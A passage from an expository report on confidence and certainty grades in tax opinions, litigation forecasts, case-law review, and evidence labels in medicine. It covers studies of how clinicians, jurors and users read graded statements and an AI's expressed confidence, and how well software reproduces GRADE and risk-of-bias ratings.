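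The IRS's *Definition of Reasonable Basis* (1998) describes the reasonable basis standard as "significantly higher than not frivolous" and more than merely arguable, but the Treasury declined to give it a number. Several commenters had warned that a number would lead people to apply the standard mechanically. The Treasury also refused to rank the standards formally, because it wanted taxpayers to work out what they owed and not their odds in court. But the regulation does put "substantial authority" between "reasonable basis" and "more likely than not", so the standards form an ordered scale with one numerical boundary, at 50%.

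Professional duties also depend on these levels. The Tax Adviser explains that tax return preparers can be penalized for an unreasonable position. They generally need substantial authority for a position, or a reasonable basis if the return discloses it, while tax shelters require "more likely than not". The American Bar Association has its own ethical standard, a "realistic possibility of success", which the UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists separately from the opinion levels. Under the regulation, advisers may not consider the chance of escaping an audit when judging substantial authority, and Treasury text published by Tax Notes sets the same rule for "more likely than not".

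Smith notes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that the "should" level has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations, whereas the levels below it correspond to protections from penalties. Clients still want a "should" opinion, sometimes because a business deal requires an opinion and sometimes for reassurance. Wood LLP acknowledges in *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* that no client is likely to be as happy with "reasonable basis" as with "should". Lawyers who write opinions therefore have a commercial reason to choose the stronger word, much as expert witnesses do.

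Opinions normally set out the facts and assumptions before the legal analysis, and their stated level of certainty applies only if those facts are true. If a lawyer's "should" opinion gives a position a 60% chance on the assumed facts, and the client has an 80% chance of proving them and loses without them, the overall chance of success is 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. The dependence on facts is easy to overlook because, as Federal Tax Procedure (2019) observes, people also use "more likely than not" for the standard by which a judge or jury finds facts in a civil trial.

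### One opinion from authorities to level

Suppose a self-employed photographer deducts $80,000 that the IRS may disallow. Her tax is $62,000 with the deduction and would be $90,000 without it. The $28,000 difference would count as substantial because it exceeds both thresholds for an individual, which are $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, here $9,000. The penalty would be 20% of $28,000, or $5,600.

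Her lawyer finds six relevant documents, all invented for this example. The last column applies the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Document | Favors | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tax Court decision on nearly identical facts, fully reasoned | Photographer | Heavy |
| Decision by an appeals court in another region, rejecting the Tax Court's view | IRS | Heavy, but does not overrule the Tax Court for this taxpayer |
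| Published IRS ruling that states a conclusion without reasons | IRS | Some, reduced by the lack of reasons |
| Private IRS letter to another taxpayer, 12 years old | Photographer | Very little, because of its age |
| Trial court decision, reversed on appeal | Photographer | None |
| Law professor's article | Photographer | None, though the authorities it cites may count |

The lawyer first asks whether the support is substantial in relation to the opposition. One closely matching, well-reasoned decision is probably enough against one appeals court decision and an unexplained ruling. The IRS could also have substantial authority for its position, since the regulation allows both sides of the same question to have it.

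To write "more likely than not", the lawyer must predict that the photographer would win. Either side could appeal, so the outcome depends mostly on the photographer's own appeals court, which has never ruled on the point. The only appeals court to consider the question sided with the IRS, so the lawyer puts the photographer's chance at 45% and writes "substantial authority". If the photographer loses, she owes the $28,000 in tax and interest on it, but not the $5,600 penalty.

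The regulation requires the lawyer to consider relevance, reasoning, age and rank, but it has no formula for combining them. Another careful lawyer might trust the Tax Court's reasoning more, estimate 55% and write "more likely than not". For an ordinary deduction the change would not affect the penalty, but for a tax shelter it could decide whether the preparer is penalized. There seems to be no public record of how often positions at each level succeed. Most opinions are confidential and the IRS never examines most returns, so lawyers may have little idea whether the positions in their "should" opinions succeed 60% of the time.

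### Whether lawyers' confidence matches their results

Litigation gives better evidence because most cases eventually have a result. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked US lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum outcome that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers interviewed 481 of them again after their cases ended. These lawyers had given themselves a 64% chance on average, and 57% met their goals.

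That 7-point gap hides larger errors at the extremes.

| Stated chance | Lawyers | Met their goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 45% | 65 | 48% |
| 46 to 55% | 97 | about 50% |
| 56 to 65% | 65 | about 53% |
| 66 to 75% | 119 | about 60% |
| 76 to 85% | 80 | about 57% |
| 86 to 100% | 55 | about 70% |

The paper's text gives only the first success rate. The others are estimates calculated from its significance tests, so they could be several percentage points off. Based on these estimates, lawyers who felt very sure of winning seem to have done only moderately better than those who expected to lose. The AUROC is roughly 0.57, about the same as Gartlehner's group found for GRADE ratings of early evidence.

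Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest. The researchers also asked some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability, but the average estimate was 64.3% with or without this step. Listing reasons does not by itself seem to make a judgment more accurate.

One explanation is that lawyers don't learn from their mistakes because they don't notice them. Afterwards, 66% of the lawyers said they had met their goal, although only 57% had. Two thirds of those who fell short were still pleased with the outcome. Taking a side also distorts judgment. In other experiments, students randomly assigned to one party in a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that party's case.

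It would be unfair to conclude from the study that lawyers are this bad at saying what the law is, because it tests more than legal judgment. Only 31% of the cases went to trial and 59% settled, so the outcome often depended on what the client would accept. The lawyers also set their own goals, and nearly 40% of those first surveyed were left out of the analysis because their trials were delayed.

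How an outcome is described can also change a lawyer's estimate of its probability. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) found that lawyers assign a higher probability to an outcome when it is described in more detail. A lawyer might give "the client wins" 50% but, when asked separately about winning by settlement, by a judge's ruling and by a jury verdict, give figures that add up to 70%. Anyone who builds a grade by breaking a legal question into parts should check that the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

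The most informative recent study, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), tested software rather than lawyers. It used 102,721 US civil cases to forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, based only on the documents filed so far. The forecasts were right 61% of the time on later cases, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". When the software gave a plaintiff's win more than a 90% chance, it was right 97% of the time. For losses, it was right 95% of the time.

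The software predicted a win or a loss with that much confidence for only about one document in twenty. Giving it more information helped with the clearer cases but not with the hardest ones. The researchers can't tell whether those cases are hard because the law is unsettled or because important facts are missing from the court file. Still, their results suggest that a legal assistant could justifiably make strong predictions if it made very few of them.

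### Counting what courts do

Lawyers also make general claims, such as "courts increasingly enforce these clauses", and support them with two or three examples. *Making Doctrinal Work More Rigorous* (Baude, Chilton and Malani, 2017) examined one volume from each of ten leading US law reviews. Of 127 articles, 56 made a claim about the state of the law in their abstracts. Only 14 of the 56 defined the full set of relevant cases and reported what it showed. The rest cited cases without explaining how the author had found them or whether they were typical.

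The paper proposes that lawyers borrow the systematic review from medicine, in four steps:

1. State a precise question.
2. Define which cases count and how to find them.
3. Explain how much weight each case gets, for example by the rank of the court, the date or the depth of its reasoning.
4. Analyze the cases and draw a conclusion no broader than the sample.

The evidence a lawyer needs depends on the claim. "At least one court has enforced this clause" needs a single case. "Courts generally enforce it" needs all the relevant cases or a fair sample of them, and "courts increasingly enforce it" also needs their dates.

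Baude and colleagues applied the method to Baude's earlier claim that the US Supreme Court never, or almost never, contradicts the original meaning of the Constitution. They took 280 decisions reported on the front page of *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2009 and removed 84 that decided no constitutional question. Among the remaining 196, they found one clear exception and eight borderline cases.

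The result is less impressive than it sounds. The reviewers looked for decisions in which the Court rejected the original meaning or said that it didn't matter, so a decision that ignored it counted as consistent with the claim. One of the researchers was also testing his own thesis. But the paper states its question and sample, so a skeptic can see the problem and recode the same 196 decisions, which isn't possible with a footnote citing three favorable cases.

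The main objection to the method is that law doesn't accumulate the way data does. If a state's highest court decides that accepting late rent waives the right to evict, forty trial judges who disagree are still wrong until that court changes its mind. Medicine has no equivalent, since a large clinical trial doesn't oblige later trials to reach the same result. A lawyer can also win with a new argument that no court has ever accepted.

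The method can give higher courts more weight, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because no number of contrary lower-court rulings can outweigh a binding decision. Forty rulings also may not be forty independent pieces of evidence, since thirty-nine of the judges may have copied the first. Cases that settle produce no ruling to count, which resembles publication bias.

Many legal claims are about how courts behave. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as a prediction of what courts will do, and a tenant deciding whether to spend $5,000 on a lawyer needs such a prediction. If local judges evict in 30 of 40 similar cases despite the higher court's rule, the tenant should know that, even if an appeal would probably succeed. Lera and colleagues found that the outcomes of similar earlier cases were the best single predictor of a new case's outcome.

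The objection seems right about what the rule is, and the reply seems right about what will happen to the tenant. An assistant could answer the two questions separately. It might report that a decision of the state's highest court favors the tenant and no later court has overruled it, and that local judges ruled for the landlord in 30 of the 40 similar cases the assistant found. If it merged the two answers into "moderate confidence", the tenant wouldn't know whether the law was unclear or local judges were ignoring it.

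## How clinicians, patients, judges and jurors read graded statements

A tenant who reads "moderate confidence" has to decide what the phrase means for the case, and perhaps whether to fight or move out. Researchers study how people interpret such labels by showing them the same facts with different labels and comparing what they believe and do. Most of these experiments involve members of the public, but some involve doctors.

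### What readers assume when there is no label

Most health advice comes without a certainty label, and readers seem to assume that the evidence behind it is good. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online trials with 2,140 US adults. Participants saw a graphic showing that eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the first trial, the graphic labeled the quality of the evidence as either high or low. The second trial added a group that saw no label. The table gives the second trial's average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

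| Label on the evidence | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | Intention to wear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| Low | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |

The group without a label reported trust about two thirds of the way from the "low" group's level to the "high" group's. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabeled evidence as if it were high quality. They acknowledge that people may instead start from a neutral view and react more strongly to "low" than to "high". Either way, leaving out the label makes weak evidence look better than it is. The graphic came from *The Lancet*, where the original version rated the evidence on eye protection as low certainty.

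The effect on trust is small. People who saw "low" reported less trust than people who saw no label, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). This means that a randomly chosen person who saw no label would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who saw "low" about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The effect on intentions is less clear. In the first trial, people who saw "low" were less inclined to wear eye protection than those who saw "high" (d = 0.18), but the second trial found no significant difference.

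The first trial also compared the phrases "quality of evidence" and "certainty of evidence", and found no difference in trust, perceived effectiveness or intentions.

Doctors may make a similar assumption about AI systems. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers didn't tell the physicians whether the system was experimental or validated, and suspect that most assumed it was validated. They didn't test this, but it fits what Schneider's group found.

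### Hedged verbs, plain language and symbols

Lay readers seem to miss the small verb changes that GRADE uses to signal certainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (2020), Büchter, Betsch and colleagues randomized 1,727 German adults to read one of eight summaries about Oroxil, an imaginary drug for tinnitus. Readers judged the drug about equally effective whether their summary read "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus" or "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus".

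Readers' views of the drug were also much the same whether a summary said that the studies were small, that the company had not published all its studies, or that the participants had all worked in noisy places. Adding a third reason for doubt to a summary with two cut the share who thought the drug might help from 56% to 47%. This drop may be chance, because the summary with three reasons did not differ significantly from one with a single reason.

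This weakens the case for listing a grade's reasons beside it, at least for patients. A doctor may know that small studies can mislead, but a patient probably needs a sentence explaining what the reasons mean together.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested such sentences in the US and Norway. Participants read a summary of a trial of wearing glasses to prevent COVID-19. The summary explained the uncertainty in plain language, in GRADE's wording or not at all. The table shows how many participants understood how uncertain the benefit was.

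| Wording | US | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |
| GRADE's wording | 33% | 42% |
| No explicit statement | 21% | 42% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds that readers recognized how little was known (odds ratio 2.05, 95% interval 1.17 to 3.57). GRADE's wording may not have helped (odds ratio 1.34, 95% interval 0.79 to 2.28). But the two intervals overlap heavily, and the trials don't establish that plain language is better than GRADE's wording. Even with the best version, about half of the Norwegians and nearly two thirds of the Americans got the wrong idea. The researchers had excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks, so ordinary readers may do worse.

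Symbols and letters can work well for simpler tasks. In *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations* (2007), Akl, Maroun and colleagues tested 84 people in a community health program. For the strength of a recommendation, 74% understood symbols and 14% understood numbers, presumably because a number doesn't show which end of the scale is better. For the quality of evidence, participants understood symbols and letters about equally well (91% and 95%). But recognizing that "A" is the top grade is much easier than working out what it means for a decision.

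### Whether clinicians read the tables correctly

Clinicians also have trouble with evidence summaries. *Do clinicians want recommendations* (2018), a trial in ten countries, gave practicing clinicians scenarios in which the evidence was of low or very low certainty. Some saw only a summary of the evidence, while others also saw a panel's recommendation. In every scenario, fewer than half of the clinicians interpreted the summary correctly. Adding the recommendation made clinicians' planned actions more appropriate in two scenarios, both with strong recommendations.

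That result covers mistakes about the size of effects as well as mistakes about certainty, so it can't show how many clinicians confuse certainty with strength of recommendation. Their choices can't reveal this confusion either, because a doctor who takes "strong recommendation" to mean "strong evidence" will prescribe the same drug as a doctor who understands both ratings. The confusion would show up later, for example when the first doctor tells a patient that the drug's benefit is well established.

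*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a weak recommendation means most informed patients would choose the treatment but a minority would not. In a survey of 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students, respondents reacted to a strong recommendation in largely the same way but varied widely in how they interpreted weak ones.

*Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1* (2016), a randomized trial, found that a new format for summary tables improved understanding among people who use systematic reviews. In another trial, 95% of guideline panelists correctly interpreted a confidence interval when the table gave the difference in risk between treatments, compared with 54% when it gave the absolute risks. Some of the clinicians' errors may therefore come from the tables rather than from grading itself.

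### Words and numbers in court

When forensic examiners use verbal scales, readers may take weak support for one side as support for the other. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) tested students and online volunteers on likelihood ratios in words and in numbers. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article on Martire's research, mock jurors who saw a ratio of 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, but those who saw its verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" evidence, thought the defendant less likely to be guilty.

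By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 should raise the chance that the defendant left a shoe mark from 20% to about 53%. A juror who hears the evidence called "weak" and lowers the estimate below 20% has moved it in the wrong direction.

Weak evidence for a claim can make people less confident in it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. One possible explanation is that jurors expect the prosecution to present its best evidence, so they take "weak" as a sign that there is nothing better. Something similar could happen if an AI assistant told a lawyer that a case "weakly supports" the client's position, though nobody seems to have tested this.

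Numerical statements are less prone to the effect. In a later experiment, 404 students and online participants read a short summary of a burglary trial, and their beliefs changed most nearly as the expert intended when the expert's opinion was expressed in numbers. But the best format may depend on the kind of evidence. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 online participants DNA or shoe-print evidence. An expert explained its strength with a likelihood ratio, a verbal equivalent or a random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person or shoe would match. Verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence in all three formats, but reflected the strength of the shoe-print evidence only when the expert used random match probabilities.

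A label can also give both words and numbers. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested how readers in 24 countries understood phrases such as "very likely" from United Nations climate reports. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones. Pairing words with numbers would be easy for likelihood ratios, and for tax opinions if lawyers could agree on the numbers. It's harder for GRADE, whose levels have no official probabilities.

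A number can also mislead readers who understand it correctly. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio*, tested likelihood ratios as high as 5,500,000 and noted that such figures omit errors like contamination and mislabeled samples. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match for one innocent suspect in 10,000, its reported matches have a likelihood ratio of only about 10,000, however rare the DNA profile is.

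The participants in most of these experiments were students or online volunteers who read a short summary. Real jurors discuss the evidence with one another, and judges have seen many experts. Either group might do better than the participants did, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

### How users judge an AI assistant's confidence

AI assistants often give no certainty label, so users judge an answer's confidence by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers to trivia or multiple-choice academic questions were right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did this less well, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60.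 They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the length did not help them spot wrong answers.

The researchers then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" in their explanations. Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain. When the researchers analyzed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

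The participants probably lacked the knowledge to use the warning. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one, so a doctor with a guideline open might benefit more than these participants did.

Small differences in wording can change how often people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured reliance rates of 4% for answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "With high certainty it's". The order makes sense, but few writers would expect a 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". All the reported rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap may come from only four people.

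### When expressing doubt helps

An earlier experiment did find better decisions. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI was right on four and wrong on four. Some participants saw its plain answers, others saw answers that sometimes expressed doubt, and another group had no AI.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
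|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without expressed doubt | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Only the first-person version was significantly better than the plain AI. A certainty grade such as "the evidence is very uncertain" is closer to the weaker, impersonal version. Participants who saw the first-person version were also less willing to use the system again, so a company may have a commercial reason to avoid it.

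The doubt in this experiment was random. The AI was as likely to express it about a right answer as about a wrong one. It improved accuracy partly because half the answers were wrong, which would be a terrible record for a current assistant. The results allow a rough estimate of when random doubt stops helping. With the impersonal version, expressing doubt lowered participants' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If a share *p* of the AI's answers is right, the gains and losses balance when:

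11.7 × p = 15.2 × (1 − p)

p ≈ 0.57

If an assistant is right more than roughly 70% of the time, adding first-person doubt to its answers at random does more harm than good, assuming that rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would lower its users' accuracy by about 9 points if it put "It's not clear" in front of every answer. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and could be some way off, but they suggest that good assistants need to express doubt where they are actually likely to be wrong.

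In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people without medical jobs a similar task, with uncertainty scores that came from the model itself. The scores covered the whole answer, each step of the model's reasoning or each word. None of the three types improved accuracy, which was 66% without scores and between 62% and 65% with them.

People who saw a score for each step checked the AI's answers less. They opened its links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less. They were also less confident in their own answers. The detailed display of uncertainty seems to have partly replaced checking, even though it didn't improve accuracy.

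People's confidence in their decisions can depend more on how certain an AI appears than on whether its advice is correct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI showed high certainty than when it showed low certainty (partial eta squared, or share of explained variation, of 0.12). They were also more confident when its advice was correct, but that effect was much smaller (0.03).

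### When doctors disagree with an AI assistant

Doctors have more knowledge for checking an answer, but they also respond to signs that it is supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians were given 16 questions each. They answered alone, saw an assistant's answer with its citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

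The next table covers the cases in which either the physician or the assistant, but not both, was right at first.

| Did the physician think a citation supported the assistant? | Assistant right: physician switched to its answer | Assistant wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians usually gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one. The right-hand column has only 48 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also didn't assign the citations at random. A physician who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have been more likely both to switch and to rate the citation as supportive.

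The same table shows that physicians often trusted the assistant too little. Their final answers were right in 141 of the 219 cases (64%), but they would have been right in 171 (78%) if they had always followed the assistant. Even when they saw no supporting citation, the assistant was right in 50 of 75 cases. These were exam-style questions, and a mistake with a patient can do far more harm, so the result doesn't mean that doctors should always follow the software. But making them more skeptical of every answer would have lowered their scores.

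*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found much more under-reliance in another experiment with dermatologists. Those who were initially wrong adopted correct AI advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Those who were initially right kept their answer when the AI gave wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%). A grade that made them trust good advice more could have helped a great deal, whereas Chanda's physicians mainly needed a way to tell which citations to believe.

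### Trust and accuracy can move separately

Some studies measure only whether a display makes people trust an AI more, which is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when using the system (p = 0.058, just short of statistical significance), but their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' confidence but left their accuracy at about 49%, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

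Lower trust can be equally misleading. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat. Participants gave an average trust rating of 4.95 to a familiar clinical score and 4.65 to an AI that displayed its performance figures, although the AI's recommendations were always correct. Greater agreement with the AI was also associated with lower trust in it. A researcher who surveyed only the participants' trust might have concluded that the display failed, even if it led them to the right diagnosis.

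There seems to be no published experiment in which lawyers or judges made a legal decision after seeing an AI's stated confidence. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), an interview study, cites research showing that an AI's accuracy strongly affects trust over repeated legal decisions. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) reports views from members of the public that ranged from never relying on AI in a dispute to using it to find overlooked points. Neither paper shows how a lawyer would respond to "80% confident" beside a case citation.

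### Unchecked high grades and ignored low ones

A high grade can discourage people from checking. One of Kim's participants said that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". In the group whose AI sometimes expressed doubt in the first person, people reported searching the web on 23% of questions when the AI sounded sure and 34% when it did not.

High-certainty results usually hold up when new trials come out, so a busy doctor can reasonably spend less time checking them and more on the others. But the grade covers only the evidence. An assistant could correctly report high certainty that a drug prevents strokes and then give the wrong dose. A doctor who reads "high" as approval of the whole answer might not look up the dose.

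Low grades carry the opposite risk, because they are so common that doctors could soon stop noticing them. At the rate in the CHIMERAS trial, a doctor who asks ten questions a day could see seven or eight low or very low grades. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but also reports clinicians dismissing alerts and losing trust after seeing an AI make mistakes.

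We don't know whether the effect of certainty grades would wear off in the same way. Schneider's participants saw one label, Kim's answered eight questions and Steyvers's answered 40, all within a single session. A company with a graded assistant could find out by recording how often doctors open the sources behind "low" and "high" answers in their first week and again after six months. If the rates for "low" and "high" answers converged, the grades would no longer be affecting what doctors check.

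## How well software reproduces expert evidence grades

A certainty grade can help doctors decide what to check only if the grade is right. When no guideline panel has graded the evidence on a question, an AI assistant must leave the grade out or generate one. Asking a language model for a grade may not work, since Tayebi Arasteh found that the grades stated by 22 openly available models were no better than chance. Other researchers have built software specifically for grading, which usually has an easier task than an assistant because human reviewers have already found the studies. A 2026 review, *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment*, found 12 tools for appraising evidence, half of which were experimental and needed human oversight.

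### Arithmetic and judgment

Grading takes four steps, and each one mixes routine work with judgment.

| Step | Routine or arithmetic | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the trial data | Copy the numbers of patients and events | Choose which reported result answers the question |
| Judge each domain | Calculate I² and the confidence interval | Decide whether a flaw matters, whether the patients are similar enough and how large a benefit is important |
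| Apply the decision rules | Subtract levels | Decide whether several mild doubts add up to a deduction |
| Report the grade with reasons | Fill in the standard wording | Explain the judgments |

GRADEpro is a program that produces GRADE tables. According to its instructions, *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, the reviewer decides how serious each problem with the evidence is. The program then subtracts the corresponding levels from the certainty rating and requires an explanation for any deduction.

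Software already does much of the routine work well. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) reports that the otto-SR system extracted trial data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for human reviewers.

Software also seems able to apply the decision rules. In the study by Kamso and colleagues, the software's suggested grade matched the reviewers' final decision for all 292 comparisons with a single trial and for 96% of the other 82, although the reviewers saw the suggestion first, which probably influenced them. But people had already rated each trial's risk of bias and indirectness, which is the hard part to automate.

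### EvidenceGRADEr and URSE

*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes EvidenceGRADEr, an early machine-learning system that predicts the grade of a body of evidence and the reasons for lowering it. The researchers trained and tested it on 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's warnings that were right with the share of real problems it caught. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows what a program would score if it reported the problem every time. The paper gives the first two figures in that column, and the other three can be calculated from how common each problem was.

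| Reason for lowering the grade | How often reviewers gave it | EvidenceGRADEr | Always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 59% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Imprecision | 55% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Inconsistency | 16% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Indirectness | 10% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Publication bias | 5% | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Šuster and colleagues conclude that software can detect risk of bias and imprecision with reasonable accuracy. That seems generous, because a program that always answered "yes" would do almost as well. The system beat that baseline by much more on indirectness and publication bias, although its scores there were still low.

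Even those gains depended on access to the review's abstract and conclusions, which the reviewers presumably wrote after grading the evidence. An assistant answering a new question would have no finished review to read. Without any text from the review, the system's score fell to 0.24 for indirectness and 0.19 for publication bias.

For the overall grade, EvidenceGRADEr had an average F1 of 0.49 across the four levels. This rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged high with moderate and low with very low. It got the full set of reasons for a grade right in only 29% of cases, and it could not explain its predictions. It also did worse on subjects missing from its training data. Its four-level F1 for mental health fell from 0.49 to 0.43 when the researchers left that field out.

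*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes a different approach. Its system, URSE, applies fixed rules to a few facts about a review. On 115 Cochrane reviews it matched the human grade 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy on the separate inputs was higher:

- 0.97 for the number of participants, which it uses to judge imprecision;
- 0.73 for risk of bias;
- 0.90 for I², which it uses to judge inconsistency;
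- 0.98 for the quality of the review's methods.

The first and third inputs are easy to compute but crude. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) recommends judging inconsistency from a chart of the individual trial results, and imprecision from the number of patients a well-planned trial would need. A rule based only on I² can't distinguish the two Shanchol trials in the cholera review, which both found clear protection, from two trials where one finds a benefit and the other finds harm.

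URSE's developers suggest combining the system with human evaluation rather than fully automating the grading, because GRADE depends on judgment and on understanding how the evidence came about.

### How small errors become a wrong grade

URSE got each input right at least 73% of the time but got more than a third of the grades wrong. If its errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the grade, the share of correct grades would be:

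0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.62

This estimate is very close to the actual 63.2%, though partly by luck, because some errors don't change the grade and the human reviewers could also lower it for indirectness or publication bias, which URSE's four inputs don't cover. The calculation still shows why accuracy on each part can be misleading. A system that judges each of GRADE's five domains correctly 90% of the time would get all five right in only 59% of cases. It would need about 98% accuracy on each domain to get all five right in 90% of cases.

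Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a body of evidence should lose one level for inconsistency, but the software misses this and wrongly deducts a level for imprecision. The final grade of "moderate" is correct, so a test that compares only the grades would count this as a success. But a doctor who reads the reason will think a larger trial would settle the matter, when the problem is that the existing trials disagree.

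### Language models and risk of bias

Most recent studies of language models cover a single domain, risk of bias, and assess it one trial at a time. Cochrane has two tools for assessing it. Reviewers using the older one, RoB 1, judge directly whether the risk is low, high or unclear in each of several areas. The newer one, RoB 2, has 22 questions in five areas. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each area (low risk, some concerns or high risk), and the worst of these usually becomes the overall rating.

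*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models followed these rules. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the rules for when to answer or skip a conditional question 98.9% of the time. Its rating of an area matched the rating the rules would give for its own answers 87.6% of the time. But only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from the first answer to the overall rating.

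The model's errors compounded across the five areas. Its ratings followed from its answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 47%, and the researchers found that all five ratings followed from the answers in 46.8% of assessments. The lowest rate, 58%, was for judging whether patients and doctors departed from the planned treatment, which has one of the more complicated sets of rules.

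A simple remedy is to have the model answer the questions and ordinary code apply the rules. Huang and colleagues tried this with eight models and compared the results with published expert ratings. Accuracy rose from 68% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 46% to 67% for Llama 4 Maverick, but stayed at 55% for GPT 5.1. The code can't correct a wrong answer, and on departures from the planned treatment, applying the rules to GPT 5.1's answers lowered its accuracy from 65% to 46%. Still, the method guarantees that the rating follows from the stated answers, so a reader can find the answer that caused a mistake.

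The study also tested whether models could quote the passage that supports a rating. On a separate set of trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right rating but a poorly matching passage in 35.5% of cases. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", which may be unfair because the study required a very close overlap with the sentences experts chose. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share ranged from 3% under the loosest definition of a match to 47% under the strictest. More worryingly, when Gemini 3.1 Pro did quote the right passage, it still gave the wrong rating 19% of the time.

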